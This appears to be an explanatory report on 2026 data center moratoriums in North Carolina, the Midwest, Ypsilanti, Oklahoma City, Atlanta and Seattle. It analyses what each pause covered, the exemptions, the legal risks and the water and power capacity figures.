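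A version from May would also have made local governments require a site assessment before approving a data center's rezoning or special use permit. That requirement would not have applied to a by-right project like Eco TIP's.

On October 28, Chatham County leaders and environmental activists called for a statewide pause. Organizers said Chatham was the sixth county in the state to do so (Taylor, 2026, *Chatham County Leaders and Environmental Activists Call for Statewide Data Center Moratorium*).

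## What did Midwestern counties and cities pause, and what did they let through?

Most of the Midwestern governments that paused data centers in April 2026 had no pending applications for them. Some acted after an unnamed company inquired about land, and others after a neighboring government approved a large project. The pauses usually covered only new applications on land these governments regulated, so large campus projects nearby continued.

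### Champaign County, Illinois

John Hall, Champaign County's planning director, said one company had made a serious proposal for land near Rising Road, west of the city of Champaign, according to CU-CitizenAccess' *Champaign County put brakes on “mystery” data centers* (2026). He wouldn't name the company because it hadn't filed an application, though he said he had signed no nondisclosure agreement. A speaker at the April 23 board meeting said her husband, a farmer, had been told of a 313-acre data center proposed in Mahomet. Three commercial data centers already operating in the county are no larger than 2,000 square feet each.

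Champaign County's 12-month pause covers data centers with at least 10,000 square feet of processing area. It applies only to land outside cities and villages, and existing facilities can keep running, according to Mahomet Daily's *Champaign County Board Places Yearlong Halt on Large Data Centers*. The draft text in a county planning memo, *Case 196-AT-26 Preliminary Memorandum* (Campo and Hall, 2026), also put pending applications on hold. North Carolina's statute would exempt some pending applications from such a hold, but no developer had filed one in Champaign County.

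On February 5 a committee of the county board reviewed draft standards, including limits on groundwater for cooling, for data centers with 10,000 square feet of processing area or a rating of 10 MW. The committee postponed the standards until June and advanced the pause. The pause kept only the floor-area test, so a 9,000-square-foot server hall drawing 10 MW would not be covered.

Construction unions wanted a nine-month moratorium. Kevin Sage, who leads a regional council of building trades, answered the complaint about temporary jobs by saying that every construction job is temporary, IPM Newsroom reported. Board member Emily Rodriguez said county staff couldn't finish the rules in nine months. Her estimate looks fair, since a task force was still working on them in mid-October.

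Residents at an August 31 hearing called the draft rules too weak. One clause would let developers limit wildlife harm to "a sustainable level of mortality", and Amanda Pankau of the conservation group Prairie Rivers Network asked how anyone would determine that level. Rodriguez told the audience, "We do not have the legal authority to ban data centers," according to IPM Newsroom's *Champaign County officials say they can’t ban data centers* (2026).

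In October the board unanimously adopted a policy against property tax breaks for hyperscale data centers. IPM Newsroom's *Champaign County Board passes resolution prohibiting tax breaks for data centers* (2026) noted that the policy covers only the county's part of the tax bill, so cities and other local governments can still offer their own tax breaks. According to the resolution, no company had approached the board about building a hyperscale center. This is consistent with Hall's account if the developers spoke only to planning staff.

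### Morgan County and the neighbor that declined to pause

Morgan County, Illinois, acted because of a decision in neighboring Sangamon County. The Sangamon County Board approved a $500 million data center in April after several contentious meetings, according to MPR News' *As people protest data centers across the Heartland, lawmakers rush to regulate* (2026). The developer, CyrusOne, plans to build it on 280 acres of farmland near the Morgan County town of Waverly.

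Sangamon County had first considered a six-month halt on final zoning decisions, but a board committee voted 5–4 against it on February 19. The county's zoning board of appeals recommended CyrusOne's data center project 5–0 the same day. CyrusOne promised about 100 permanent jobs and $5 million to $6 million in additional property taxes, according to Springfield Business Journal's *Logan County takes its time on data center proposal*.

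Other places declined a pause without approving a project. In Collinsville, Illinois, the planning commission recommended a 12-month pause in December 2025, but the council never adopted one, and in March the commission began discussing a zoning change instead. Archbold, Ohio, shelved its proposed pause and then chose to study the possible effects of data centers. Village officials had not confirmed any formal project.

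Morgan County's commissioners moved a meeting up from May 11 to April 27 to vote on their pause. Residents brought a petition with more than 360 signatures, Scott reported. The county has no zoning ordinance, so its pause must rest on a county power other than interim zoning. The state's attorney decided to shorten the pause to six months, which looks prudent because his counterpart in Logan County later declared a 12-month pause invalid.

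By September, Morgan County still had no formal proposal, but residents had collected more than 1,100 signatures for an advisory referendum, according to WLDS's *Morgan County data center moratorium end drawing near* (2026). On October 26 the commissioners unanimously extended the pause by six months. WLDS's *Six Month Moratorium Extension for Data Centers* (2026) reported that Commissioner Michael Woods wanted time for public meetings and expert advice, while Chairman Mike Wankel wanted to see what state legislators did in November. The extension brings the pause to about 12 months, the length Woods had originally requested.

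Jacksonville, the county seat, needs its own pause to cover land inside the city. An alderman proposed a six-month pause, but a committee meeting to start work on it in early November was not held for lack of a quorum, according to WLDS's *Moratorium for City Needs Council Action* (2026).

### Carver and other places that acted early

The city council of Carver, Minnesota, voted unanimously on April 6 to pause data center development for up to one year. No developer had proposed a data center, and the city had no parcel large enough for one. Erin Smith, the city's community development director, was concerned about land just outside the border that Carver might annex later, according to CC Local News' *Carver Adopts Data Center Moratorium* (2026).

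City attorney Dave Anderson told the council that a permanent ban might be possible, but that the city couldn't prohibit data centers while allowing very similar industrial uses. He also warned that a large company might sue to make an example of a city.

Eagan, another Minnesota city, already faces such a suit. Its one-year pause, adopted in February, covers data centers that use more than 20 MW or sit within 500 feet of residential land, according to *Minnesota Moratoria* (2026). Eagan Capital, a data center owner, sued in June for $50,000, arguing that the city lacked the authority to adopt the pause, as reported in MPR News' *Lawsuit filed against city of Eagan over one-year data center moratorium* (2026). That argument looks difficult under Minnesota's moratorium statute.

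Officials in DeKalb County, Indiana, feared that a developer would lock in the existing rules by applying before the county had written new ones. The commissioners unanimously adopted a six-month pause on April 13, with draft rules due in early fall, according to *Indiana Moratoria*.

In Ohio, Tiffin wanted time to choose between zoning rules and a ban while state legislators considered their own measures. Ravenna had in mind a former General Electric factory that already had a 500-server bitcoin mine and whose owner was interested in a data center there, according to *Ohio Moratoria*.

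### Why Ohio and Michigan lead the counts

Ohio and Michigan lead the count partly because many of their townships regulate land use themselves. Townships account for 21 of the 34 entries in *Michigan Moratoria*, while all 11 of Indiana's entries are counties. Six townships in one Michigan county that each adopt a pause add six to the total, but an Indiana county can cover a similar area with one pause.

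The number of pauses is therefore a poor guide to how much land they cover. More than 50 Michigan communities had paused data centers by late August, according to the law firm Dykema's *Can You Still Develop a Data Center in Michigan?* (2026), which compared the combined area to Rhode Island. Fifty townships of the standard 36 square miles would cover about 3 percent of Michigan's land, and a township next to one with a pause may have none.

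Both states also had many large proposals. *New data center legislation roundup, April 2026* (Thompson and Richesin, 2026) puts planned investment around Columbus, Ohio, in the tens of billions of dollars. Residents of Mount Orab, Ohio, fought a data center proposed for about 1,200 acres after elected officials signed nondisclosure agreements, and the village adopted a 180-day pause in March.

Michigan attracted developers with suitable land, a sales tax exemption and more options for buying power than some other states offer, according to the law firm Varnum's *Michigan's Data Center Moment* (2026). The data centers seeking power from DTE Electric could need as much electricity as six nuclear plants the size of Michigan's Palisades plant would produce, WKAR (2026) reported.

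A proposal in one township can prompt pauses in several others. The village of Romeo, Michigan, acted because of a 312-acre project in neighboring Washington Township. Near Toledo, Ohio, officials in Monclova Township were considering a possible 200-acre site and worried that the city of Maumee would annex land and take the decision away from them.

### Howell Township and Saline Township

In Howell Township, Michigan, a developer wanted to rezone more than 1,000 acres for a roughly $1 billion campus linked to Meta. The township adopted a six-month pause on November 20, 2025, and the developer withdrew its rezoning request in December.

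The pause may have contributed to the withdrawal, but even without a pause, the township board could have stopped the project by refusing the rezoning the developer needed.

Refusing a data center can lead to a lawsuit, as it did in Saline Township. The township's board turned down a rezoning for one in September 2025. The developer, Related Digital, sued, and the township settled the next month on terms that let the project proceed. The 1,383 MW campus, planned for Oracle and OpenAI, would use power equal to about a quarter of DTE's current load, according to WKAR's figures.

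The nearby city of Saline, which had no data center proposal of its own, adopted a 12-month pause in January 2026. The pause could not apply to the township's project.

Michigan townships also have reason to be cautious because state law generally forbids them from excluding a land use entirely where there is a demonstrated need for it. Lenox Township cited the risk of violating that law when it adopted a four-month pause in February.

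### What the pauses left alone

The pauses often didn't apply to projects that had already filed applications. Aurora, Illinois, exempted previously filed applications, remodeling and routine maintenance from the pause it adopted in September 2025, according to *Illinois Moratoria*. When the city replaced the pause with permanent rules in March 2026, it had five data centers and five more in development. Norton, Ohio, had one application under review when it adopted its pause, and council discussion indicated that the pause wouldn't affect that project.

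Annexation can also exempt a site from a pause. Canton Township's April pause does not cover land that the city of Canton had annexed and already slated for data centers. The February pause in Shelby County, Indiana, left out a project by the developer Prologis because the city of Shelbyville was annexing and rezoning the land. Annexation could exempt sites in Champaign County too, since the county's rules stop at city limits.

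Some governments still allowed smaller facilities. Mattoon, Illinois, which adopted its pause on September 1, exempted new data centers of up to 21,780 square feet, or half an acre. According to the City of Mattoon's *City Council Passes Data Center Moratorium* (2026), the pause also covers land up to 1.5 miles outside the city where Mattoon has zoning authority. This makes it harder for developers to avoid the pause by building just outside the city limits.

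Several of the region's largest projects already had approval. In Illinois, Joliet approved a 795-acre campus and Yorkville approved a 1,037-acre one, which residents sued to stop. In Lebanon, Indiana, Meta began building a 1 GW campus on 1,500 acres in 2026, according to CU-CitizenAccess' *Champaign County seeking legal counsel to regulate data centers* (2026). Boone County (2026), which includes Lebanon, announced a moratorium in June, after construction had started.

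The village of Ashville, Ohio, adopted a 180-day pause in December 2025 in response to a data center proposed by EdgeConneX. It later rescinded the pause, and officials took up a resolution for a development and supply agreement.

### The pauses that followed

The neighboring Illinois cities of Bloomington and Normal adopted six-month pauses in May, according to States Newsroom's *More cities are pressing pause on data centers as local backlash grows* (2026). Both were due to end in November, and neither has an extension on record. Jackson Township, near Columbus, voted unanimously for a one-year pause on May 12. In its *Letter to the Community Data Center* (2026), the township called technology companies' pressure on the region unprecedented.

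In late May, Huron County, Michigan, approved a three-year pause, far longer than most governments have allowed for writing new rules. It is also six times as long as any pause a Michigan appeals court has upheld, so it could be difficult to defend. In Michigan Public's *Michigan communities are hitting pause on data centers. The clock is ticking* (2026), the municipal lawyer Christopher Patterson explained that new rules take time because communities usually begin with their master plan, which sets land-use goals for decades, and then work out where data centers fit.

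### Where the April pauses stand

Most of the Midwestern pauses from April were due to last until spring 2027. The shortest reached their planned end dates in October, and only Morgan County has an extension on record. Where no exact end date is available, the table uses the adoption date and the pause's length.

| Place | Main limit or exemption | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Champaign County, Illinois | Only large data centers on unincorporated land | In force until mid-April 2027; rules in draft in October |
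| Morgan County, Illinois | New applications only | Extended to about late April 2027 |
| Carver, Minnesota | City land only | Due to end in April 2027 |
| DeKalb County, Indiana | None on record | Due to end in mid-October 2026; no extension or new rules on record |
| Massillon, Ohio | None on record | Due to end in early October 2026; no extension or new rules on record |
| Tallmadge, Ohio | Owners can appeal on grounds of hardship | Due to end in mid-October 2026; no extension or new rules on record |
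| Canton Township, Ohio | Land annexed by Canton and already slated for data centers | Due to end in April 2027 |
| Avon, Findlay, Kent, Providence Township, Ravenna and Tiffin, Ohio | Vary | Due to end in April 2027, or earlier in Tiffin if its zoning review is finished |
| Shawnee Township, Ohio | None on record; also covers solar and battery storage | Due to end in October 2027 |

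## Can a water utility refuse to serve a data center?

A water utility can usually refuse to serve a new data center if it lacks the capacity, but its legal position is much weaker if it has capacity to spare. The Ypsilanti Community Utilities Authority (YCUA), in southeastern Michigan, paused water and sewer service to new data centers on April 22, 2026, without first finding that it lacked capacity for either. The pause blocked service to a computing center that the University of Michigan plans to build with Los Alamos National Laboratory, a federal nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico.

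### The project and its exemption from zoning

The University of Michigan owns 144 acres beside the Huron River in Ypsilanti Township, which has 54,000 residents and is one of the poorer communities in its county (Gardner, 2026). The university plans to build about 240,000 square feet there for federal research, some of it classified, and 50,000 for academic research. Los Alamos would pay $300 million of the $1.25 billion cost, the university $220 million and the state $100 million. The university would arrange financing for the other $630 million.

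The center would draw 50 MW when it opens and up to 100 MW several years later. Steven Ceccio, the project's leader, said in The University Record's *A closer look at Los Alamos, U-M research facility* that it could use 500,000 gallons of water a day at full operation.

The university says the facility is "not a commercial data center" and will use less than a tenth of the energy of one. The energy comparison is true for the 1,383 MW campus in nearby Saline Township, but many commercial data centers are smaller than 100 MW.

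Residents also object to the center's purpose. A Los Alamos official told The Michigan Daily in January that the laboratory would do nuclear weapons research there, according to Michigan Public's *Michigan utility OKs 12-month ban on supplying water for data centers* (2026). The university describes the work as computer modeling to keep the existing stockpile safe and reliable, with no nuclear materials on site. On March 31 the township board voted to oppose the project anywhere in the township, partly because it might become a target for foreign adversaries.

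Ypsilanti Township couldn't stop the project by refusing a rezoning, as Howell Township could have done. Michigan's constitution gives the elected regents control over the university's affairs, and the township accepts in its *Data Center Information* that the university is exempt from local zoning. The university doesn't pay property tax either, so the township wouldn't get the revenue that often persuades local officials to accept a data center. In June, state legislators proposed ending the zoning exemption, but no such law is on record.

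The university still needed water. It has promised not to draw on the river or local groundwater, and it plans to buy any municipal water from YCUA, which the township and the city of Ypsilanti created. Two township officials, Supervisor Brenda Stumbo and Trustee Gloria Peterson, sit on YCUA's five-member board. On April 15 the township board asked YCUA for a pause.

### What the utility's board adopted

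The Ypsilanti Community Utilities Authority (YCUA) board approved the pause a week later. The World Socialist Web Site, a partisan outlet, reports in *Ypsilanti utility board halts University of Michigan nuclear weapons data center* (2026) that the vote was unanimous. The text of Resolution 26-08 is in the packet for YCUA's *Board of Commissioners Meeting* (2026).

The resolution covers large and medium-sized data centers, AI computing facilities and "high-performance computational centers". It doesn't define any of these terms or set a minimum size. The last category closely matches the university's description of its project, so calling the project something other than a data center doesn't exempt it.

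YCUA may not connect these facilities, reserve capacity for them or commit to new pipes. It also may not issue a *will-serve letter*, a written promise of future service that a developer can show to lenders and permitting agencies.

News reports called this a 12-month pause, but the resolution sets a period of "not less than 12 months" and keeps the pause in force until YCUA finishes six studies:

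- **Water supply:** peak demand, drought and emergencies.
- **Sewage:** treatment capacity, and the temperature and chemistry of the wastewater.
- **Customers' bills:** how to keep existing customers from paying for a data center's equipment.
- **Construction:** the upgrades a data center would need, at its own expense.
- **Environment:** a general review of effects and sustainability.
- **Emergencies:** how well the system would cope with a failure.

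The Ypsilanti Community Utilities Authority (YCUA) must use outside experts where appropriate, open the studies to comment, and report on them every quarter. The moratorium can end no earlier than April 22, 2027.

The board wrote in its findings that a data center may use up to five million gallons of water a day and that YCUA had not yet shown it could meet such demand. The board relied on *Cooling the Cloud*, a 2025 white paper from the American Water Works Association, a trade group. The paper calls for careful planning before data centers arrive, but it also describes water utilities as "well-equipped to respond" to them.

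Other findings have less to do with running a water system. The board criticized Michigan's tax exemption for data centers because it reduces revenue for schools and local governments. A court is unlikely to accept that as a reason to withhold water.

### How refusing service differs from refusing a permit

Courts usually defer to a council on land use, but a utility has less freedom because its customers often have no other supplier. In most states a utility has a *duty to serve*, which means it must supply anyone in its territory who pays and follows its rules, and must treat similar customers alike.

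Lack of capacity is the best-established exception. In *Swanson v. Marin Municipal Water District* (1976), a California appeals court upheld a halt on new water connections because the district faced a shortage. The court also expected the district to keep trying to increase its supply.

That same year, in *Robinson v. City of Boulder*, Colorado's Supreme Court ruled against a city that had refused water and sewer service for a different reason. Boulder had turned down a housing project outside its limits because the project conflicted with its growth plans. The court held that the city could refuse only for reasons related to the utility itself. The court later overruled part of that decision, and neither case binds a Michigan judge, but together they show that the legality of a refusal can depend on the reason for it.

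A utility's obligations outside the communities that own it often depend on contracts. YCUA serves several other communities in Washtenaw and Wayne counties. Its territory includes the Augusta Township site where the developer Thor Equities wants to build a $1 billion data center. Augusta's board approved the rezoning, but YCUA's pause applies there too, so a utility created by two communities can hold up a project that a third has approved. If a service contract guarantees Augusta a certain amount of capacity, the township could argue that the pause breaches the contract.

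### The university's objection

The university threatened legal action on April 21, the day before the vote. 404 Media's *University Claims Withholding Water From Nuclear Weapons Data Center Is 'Unlawfully Discriminatory'* quotes the letter. The university argued that a utility may pause service only for reasons such as a documented shortage, a public health problem or genuine trouble with financing. It said YCUA had no evidence of a shortage and called the pause a pretext that singled out data centers "by label rather than by utility impact".

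Some of the university's best evidence came from YCUA's own managers. Executive director Luther Blackburn had estimated that the project would use about 200,000 gallons a day and that it would take eight to ten million to strain the system, according to the Ann Arbor Observer. Another manager, Sean Knapp, had said that adding the project as a customer would help hold down overall costs.

After the April vote, Blackburn gave a lower figure for spare sewage treatment capacity, four to five million gallons a day. He also said YCUA's last wastewater plan was from 2018 and needed updating.

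| Demand or capacity | Gallons a day |
|---|---|
| University project, Blackburn's earlier estimate | 200,000 |
| University project at full operation | Up to 500,000 |
| Thor Equities project | About 1 million |
| Largest data centers, according to the resolution | Up to 5 million |
| YCUA's spare sewage treatment capacity | 4–5 million |
| YCUA's spare water supply, according to the university | 8–10 million |

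By these figures, the two known projects could not use up the spare treatment capacity, although Stumbo told the April meeting that "two large data centers could take our capacity just like that". Even if all their water went into the sewers, they would use 30 to 38 percent of that capacity, and the university's project alone would use 10 to 13 percent. Evaporative cooling would lower these shares, because much of the water would never reach the sewers. The board overlooked this when it wrote that every gallon a data center uses will need treatment.

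YCUA can still reasonably argue for studying the question before it commits. A will-serve letter could tie up capacity for decades, more developers are making inquiries, and cooling water may contain chemicals that the treatment plant wasn't designed to handle. Blackburn told 404 Media that he believed YCUA had acted lawfully and followed industry best practices.

The discrimination claim is harder to answer. A food plant that wanted 500,000 gallons a day could still apply for service, while a much smaller computing center could not. YCUA could have avoided this by pausing all new connections above a certain volume. The university could also point out that the township opposed the project over nuclear weapons research two weeks before it asked for the pause.

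The clearest cases of limited capacity involve small systems. *Cooling the Cloud* describes a water authority in Bessemer, Alabama, that can supply about six million gallons a day. The authority was asked to provide a third of that, two million gallons a day, to a proposed data center and said it would need major upgrades to do so.

A similar discrimination claim is already in court in California. The developer suing Imperial County over its moratorium has also sued the Imperial Irrigation District for refusing to supply water to its 330 MW data center. It alleges that the district discriminates against industrial water users, according to The Desert Review's *Data center developer sues IID over water service denial* (2026). There is no record of a ruling, or of another water utility copying Ypsilanti's pause.

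### AEP Ohio's halt on new connections

AEP Ohio, an electric utility that serves the Columbus area, stopped signing agreements with new data centers in central Ohio in March 2023 and didn't resume for more than two years. Its transmission lines there couldn't carry all the power that developers wanted. Data centers with signed agreements could still connect.

The halt ended after the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio approved a large-load tariff in July 2025. The tariff applies to new data centers above 25 MW. Each must pay for at least 85 percent of the power it reserves, so a data center that reserves 100 MW and uses 60 MW would pay for 85 MW. This requirement lasts for up to 12 years, including a four-year period in which the data center's demand can grow. Developers must also show that they can afford the project, and they must pay an exit fee if they cancel.

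Technology companies opposed separate terms for data centers, but the commission approved them. Requests for power fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW once the terms applied, so many of the earlier requests were probably speculative.

AEP Ohio had better grounds for its halt than YCUA has for its pause. The company could identify the lines that were too small, and a state regulator reviewed the terms that ended the halt. YCUA has so far identified only a risk of a shortage. Its study of customers' bills could still lead to similar terms for water, such as a minimum charge and advance payment for new pipes.

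### What happened after April

YCUA's staff began preparing a request for proposals for the six studies, but no completed study is on record. The university kept looking at two sites in the township. On August 11 it chose the one beside the river, on Textile Road. Township officials learned of the decision by text message moments before the announcement. "We're going to fight," the township's attorney, Doug Winters, told Gardner.

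A week later the township tried to delay the project's power supply. Its board unanimously adopted a 180-day pause on new electrical infrastructure, 404 Media reported, and asked for studies of noise and the effects on existing customers. The project needs its own substation, which the utility DTE would operate on 20 acres of the site. The pause is due to end in mid-February 2027, long before the center needs power.

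On November 19 the regents approved the project by a vote of 7–1. *‘We don't want your community benefits’* (Allnutt, 2026) reports that they authorized up to $785 million in construction costs. The township said it would sue, according to *U-M Regents approve 'research computing center' in Ypsilanti Township* (Samilton, 2026). There is no record of a lawsuit by the university against YCUA.

The water pause has not visibly delayed the project. The university expects to start construction in late 2027 and begin operating in 2030, so a pause that ends in April 2027 would be over before construction starts. But the university plans to finish the design by July 2027, and until YCUA can issue a will-serve letter, it must design the cooling system without a guaranteed water supply. A delay becomes more likely if the studies take much longer than a year.

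The pause may have influenced the design. The university is now comparing several cooling systems and considering reclaimed wastewater, which would greatly reduce the data center's need for drinking water. It attributes this work to community feedback and doesn't mention the pause. Reclaimed wastewater would also weaken YCUA's argument about water supply, though the data center would still need sewer service, which the pause also covers.

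## How did Oklahoma City, Atlanta and Seattle decide?

Oklahoma City paused new data centers in April 2026, and Seattle paused large ones in June. Atlanta's council was debating where to allow data centers. In each city, some large projects could still go ahead.

### Oklahoma City's pause

Beltline Energy, an Atlanta-based developer, wanted to build Oklahoma City's first hyperscale data center on 295.5 acres near Interstate 40, at the city's western edge. It had agreed to buy about 184 more acres from a public authority in neighboring Yukon. By January 2026, the city's planning commission had backed the rezoning 7–0, according to OK Energy Today's *Data center wins rezoning approval from OKC planning board* (2026). Neighbors objected to the noise and the demand for power and water. One neighbor worried that nobody had a plan for removing the building once it was obsolete.

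Oklahoma City's zoning code had no category for data centers. In a memo to the council, the city manager, Freeman (2026), asked for a moratorium while staff studied the effects of data centers and added a category for them to a code revision already under way. The council unanimously approved the moratorium on April 21 as an emergency ordinance, so it took effect immediately.

Oklahoma City's pause stopped rezonings and permits for new or expanded data centers of any size. It was due to end on December 31, 2026, or earlier if the council adopted new zoning rules, and owners could appeal. The pause exempted two pending rezoning cases, according to the City of Oklahoma City's *Oklahoma City Council approves moratorium on new data centers* (2026). These appear to be the two halves of Beltline's site, though local reports describe them as two projects.

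Oklahoma City Mayor David Holt justified the pause by saying that whenever cities seemed to have settled on a national model for data centers, it collapsed, according to KGOU's *Oklahoma City leaders approve data center moratorium* (2026).

Trevor Francis, who runs a data center on the Expand Energy campus, asked the council to wait two weeks. He also operates the plant that cools the campus buildings, and he needed permits to update it before summer. Holt replied that a delay would bring applications from "a thousand data centers" (Oklahoma City Free Press, *City Council puts hold on data centers to study electricity, water use*, 2026). The council refused but promised to clarify the ordinance within weeks.

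### The 75 MW exemption

On May 19 the council voted 7–2 to let data centers of up to 75 MW apply for zoning and permits again. Holt had proposed the change, and about 150 data center workers came to the meeting, according to OK Energy Today's *Oklahoma City offers data center exemptions* (2026). Their turnout may have helped the change pass, but the council had already promised to accommodate smaller facilities.

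A city lawyer said the exemption was meant for "enterprise data centers", which run a company's internal systems, such as payroll and finance. The limit is high for that purpose. In Pawhuska, a much smaller Oklahoma city, a proposal for an AI data center of only 8 to 10 MW near an elementary school prompted a pause in April, according to *Oklahoma Moratoria* (2026).

The amendment also exempted two projects by name, which led to complaints of favoritism. Oklahoma City Free Press' *City Council’s data center exemptions raise questions of favoritism* (2026) identifies them as:

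- Francis's facility on the Expand Energy campus, which runs at 10 MW and serves the AI company Cerebras;
- the 7725 Connect development, home to the Rack59 data center, which has a 40 MW substation and advertises up to 175 MW of capacity.

City officials implied that both expansions would stay below 75 MW, in which case neither needed its own exemption. If one grows beyond 75 MW, the exemption gives its owner an advantage over competitors the council didn't name. Councilwoman JoBeth Hamon, who voted no, said the owners should have applied to the Board of Adjustment, the city body that already hears requests for exceptions.

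### Beltline's approval and the longer pause

The council approved Beltline's zoning on October 27, after postponing the decision twelve times since March 10. *City Council approves zoning for massive data center in west OKC* (Fieldcamp, 2026) reports that the city and the developer used those months to negotiate over noise, utilities and other concerns. David Box, the developer's attorney, called the result the "most restrictive and most regulated" agreement of its kind he had worked on in the city. The negotiations suggest that a city can win conditions from a project that its pause doesn't cover, since Beltline still needed rezoning that the council could have refused.

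Two weeks later, on November 10, the council unanimously extended the pause through December 2027, still only for data centers above 75 MW. *City Council extends pause on new data centers through end of 2027* (Fieldcamp, 2026) reported that the planning director, Geoff Butler, said staff would work with a consultant and community stakeholders on the zoning rules. Like Charlotte, the city needed far more time than it had planned. The council first approved a pause of eight months, and it will last more than 20 if it runs to its new end date.

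### Tulsa's protection for projects under way

Tulsa, Oklahoma's second-largest city, adopted its pause on March 25, four weeks before Oklahoma City did. Councilor Laura Bellis had proposed a year, and her colleague Phil Lakin suggested 90 days because a long pause might deter businesses. They settled on nine months, and the vote was unanimous, according to the Tulsa Flyer (2026). All 19 residents who spoke supported the pause.

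Much of the anger in Tulsa was about Project Anthem, a $1 billion data center on 340 acres in east Tulsa. The city's pause exempted the project's first phase and a pending zoning case for its second. It also didn't affect Project Clydesdale, which was already under construction in north Tulsa. On April 21, the day Oklahoma City adopted its pause, officials announced that Project Anthem's developer was Meta.

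Tulsa's zoning code did have a category for data centers, but it grouped them with light industry, which is meant to have little effect on its surroundings. A draft from the city's planning office would allow data centers above 100,000 square feet only in heavier industrial zones. It would also increase the required distance from homes and other protected uses from 250 to 1,500 feet, the Tulsa Flyer (2026) reported in August. Bellis wanted the rules to be based on electricity and water as well as floor area, and Oklahoma City's pause already uses electrical load.

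Tulsa's planning office was supposed to report about every 60 days but had produced only one report after five months. In early December, councilors were likely to extend the pause through 2027 and expected to finish the rules by March 31, according to Tomlinson (2026) in *Tulsa data center moratorium likely to be extended through 2027*.

### Atlanta's siting rules and the counties around it

Atlanta had restricted data centers before the 2026 wave. In September 2024, its council barred new ones near rail stations and around the Beltline, a loop of trails and parks with planned transit. Supporters wanted to keep that land for housing, shops and other uses that bring people to the area. The restrictions have no end date, but they leave other parts of the city open to data centers.

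Atlanta's council again considered where data centers could be located in April 2026. Bommarito's inventory doesn't list Atlanta among that month's pauses, and no final vote on the April siting proposals is on record.

Rules about location can protect a neighborhood from noise or a large windowless building, but they do little about demand on the grid. Atlanta also has less control over electricity than Seattle, because its supplier, Georgia Power, is an investor-owned company whose rates the state regulates.

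Several Georgia counties chose pauses instead. Douglas, Coweta, DeKalb and Monroe adopted them in 2025 and early 2026, and Cherokee extended its pause in August 2026. Douglas lies west of Atlanta, Coweta southwest, DeKalb east and Cherokee north. Monroe is much farther away, near Macon.

Part of Atlanta is in DeKalb County, but DeKalb's pause doesn't apply inside the city. The county pauses could push developers toward Atlanta. That seems unlikely for the largest campuses, which need hundreds of acres, but smaller data centers could be built there instead.

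### Seattle: from five proposals to 93,000 emails

Seattle owns its electric utility, Seattle City Light, which also serves some neighboring cities. In April 2026, the utility disclosed that four companies wanted to build five large data centers with a combined maximum demand of 369 MW. It had signed nondisclosure agreements and wouldn't name the companies or the sites, according to Kim's *Five large data centers eyed for Seattle*.

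At full capacity, the five proposed data centers would use about a third as much power as the whole city uses on an average day, and nearly ten times as much as the roughly 30 data centers already there. They would probably use less, because data centers rarely run at full capacity. If they averaged half their capacity, they would use about a sixth as much power as the city.

City Light still had reason to be careful, because it had used up its savings buying electricity elsewhere in recent dry years, though its dams often produce more than Seattle needs. It also expected to need nearly twice as much generating capacity by 2033 for electric vehicles, building heat and population growth. The utility was already drafting terms that would probably make large data centers find their own power and pay for any grid upgrades.

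Three groups organized the opposition: the climate group 350 Seattle, the activist group Troublemakers and the local chapter of the Democratic Socialists of America. They had been holding public discussions about AI since the previous fall, so they were ready when the news broke. Supporters of a pause sent the council more than 37,000 letters in about 30 hours, according to KIRO 7's *Pushback swiftly grows against data center proposal in Seattle* (2026).

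FOX 13 Seattle's *Seattle mayor responds to growing concerns surrounding data center proposals* reported that the campaign had sent more than 54,000 emails by the day Mayor Katie Wilson responded. In *Statement on data centers*, Wilson said that the city had not approved any new data centers and that her team was "exploring a moratorium". *Seattle Advances Data Center Moratorium, Amid Public Backlash* (Sundberg, 2026) put the total at 93,270 emails by May 20. The number of people who wrote may be much lower, since one person could send several emails.

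Two companies withdrew before the council acted. One, which City Light didn't name, canceled within a week. The other, Sabey, dropped a request for 68 MW at its campus in Tukwila, just south of Seattle, citing design constraints. That left Equinix and Prologis with three proposed data centers totaling 249 MW, according to Government Technology's *Data Center Developers Pull Seattle Plans Amid Opposition*. By subtraction, the unnamed company had wanted 52 MW. Public anger, City Light's cost estimates or ordinary business reasons could explain either withdrawal.

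### What Seattle adopted

The Seattle City Council voted 9–0 on June 9 for a one-year data center moratorium, and Wilson signed it on June 11 (*Ordinance 127447*, 2026). Washington law allows the moratorium to last a full year because the council also approved a work plan. The council can extend it by six months.

Seattle's moratorium covers data centers with a capacity above 20 megavolt-amperes (MVA), which is equivalent to 20 MW or slightly less. A 50 MW project could therefore apply in Oklahoma City but not in Seattle.

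The council wanted to protect smaller colocation centers, which serve 911 call centers, hospitals and cancer researchers, according to Seattle City Council's *City Council passes emergency data center moratorium and policy framework*. GeekWire reported that the roughly 30 existing data centers are exempt and can each add up to 20 MVA. If all of them did, which is very unlikely, they would add 600 MVA, more than the five original proposals combined. The pause therefore doesn't cap the total growth in demand.

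Krieg (2026), in *Seattle’s Historic Moratorium Didn’t Stop This Data Center*, reports that two large new projects also entered the permitting process just before the pause took effect. Council members had announced the pause about a month before they adopted it, which gave developers time to apply. In Oklahoma City, Holt had refused a two-week delay to avoid giving developers that chance.

Krieg also calls Seattle the first major US city to pause large data centers, but Oklahoma City had done so seven weeks earlier.

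Joe Nguyen, who heads the Seattle Metropolitan Chamber of Commerce, told Axios that the city's approach was "more symbolic" than functional because developers would build elsewhere. Total electricity use may indeed not fall, but the location matters to City Light's customers because a data center on another utility's network won't compete for City Light's engineers or need new City Light equipment.

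Seattle's land-use pause also can't stop a data center in Tukwila, where one of the three remaining proposals was located, but City Light's electricity rates can apply there. Along with the pause, the council passed a resolution on data center policy and planned a separate electricity rate for large new customers, including those outside the city limits.

At a July hearing, speakers urged the council to keep the restrictions, and some wanted a permanent ban. According to KIRO 7's *‘Ban data centers entirely’* (2026), the city was considering whether to renew the pause, write permanent rules or prohibit new AI data centers. GeekWire reported that permanent rules were due in early 2027.

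### Why the decisions differed

| | Oklahoma City | Atlanta | Seattle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric utility | Investor-owned | Investor-owned | City-owned |
| Power requested | No public total | No public total | 369 MW, later 249 MW |
| Who pressed for action | The city manager; the industry then sought exemptions | Council members, over the use of land | Activist groups, through a mass email campaign |
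| What the city wanted to keep | Smaller data centers and projects under way | Land near transit and the Beltline for other uses | Data centers that serve hospitals and emergency services |
| Decision | Pause from April 21, 2026, now through December 2027, for data centers above 75 MW | Limits on location since 2024; no citywide pause on record | One-year pause from June 11, 2026, for data centers above 20 MVA |

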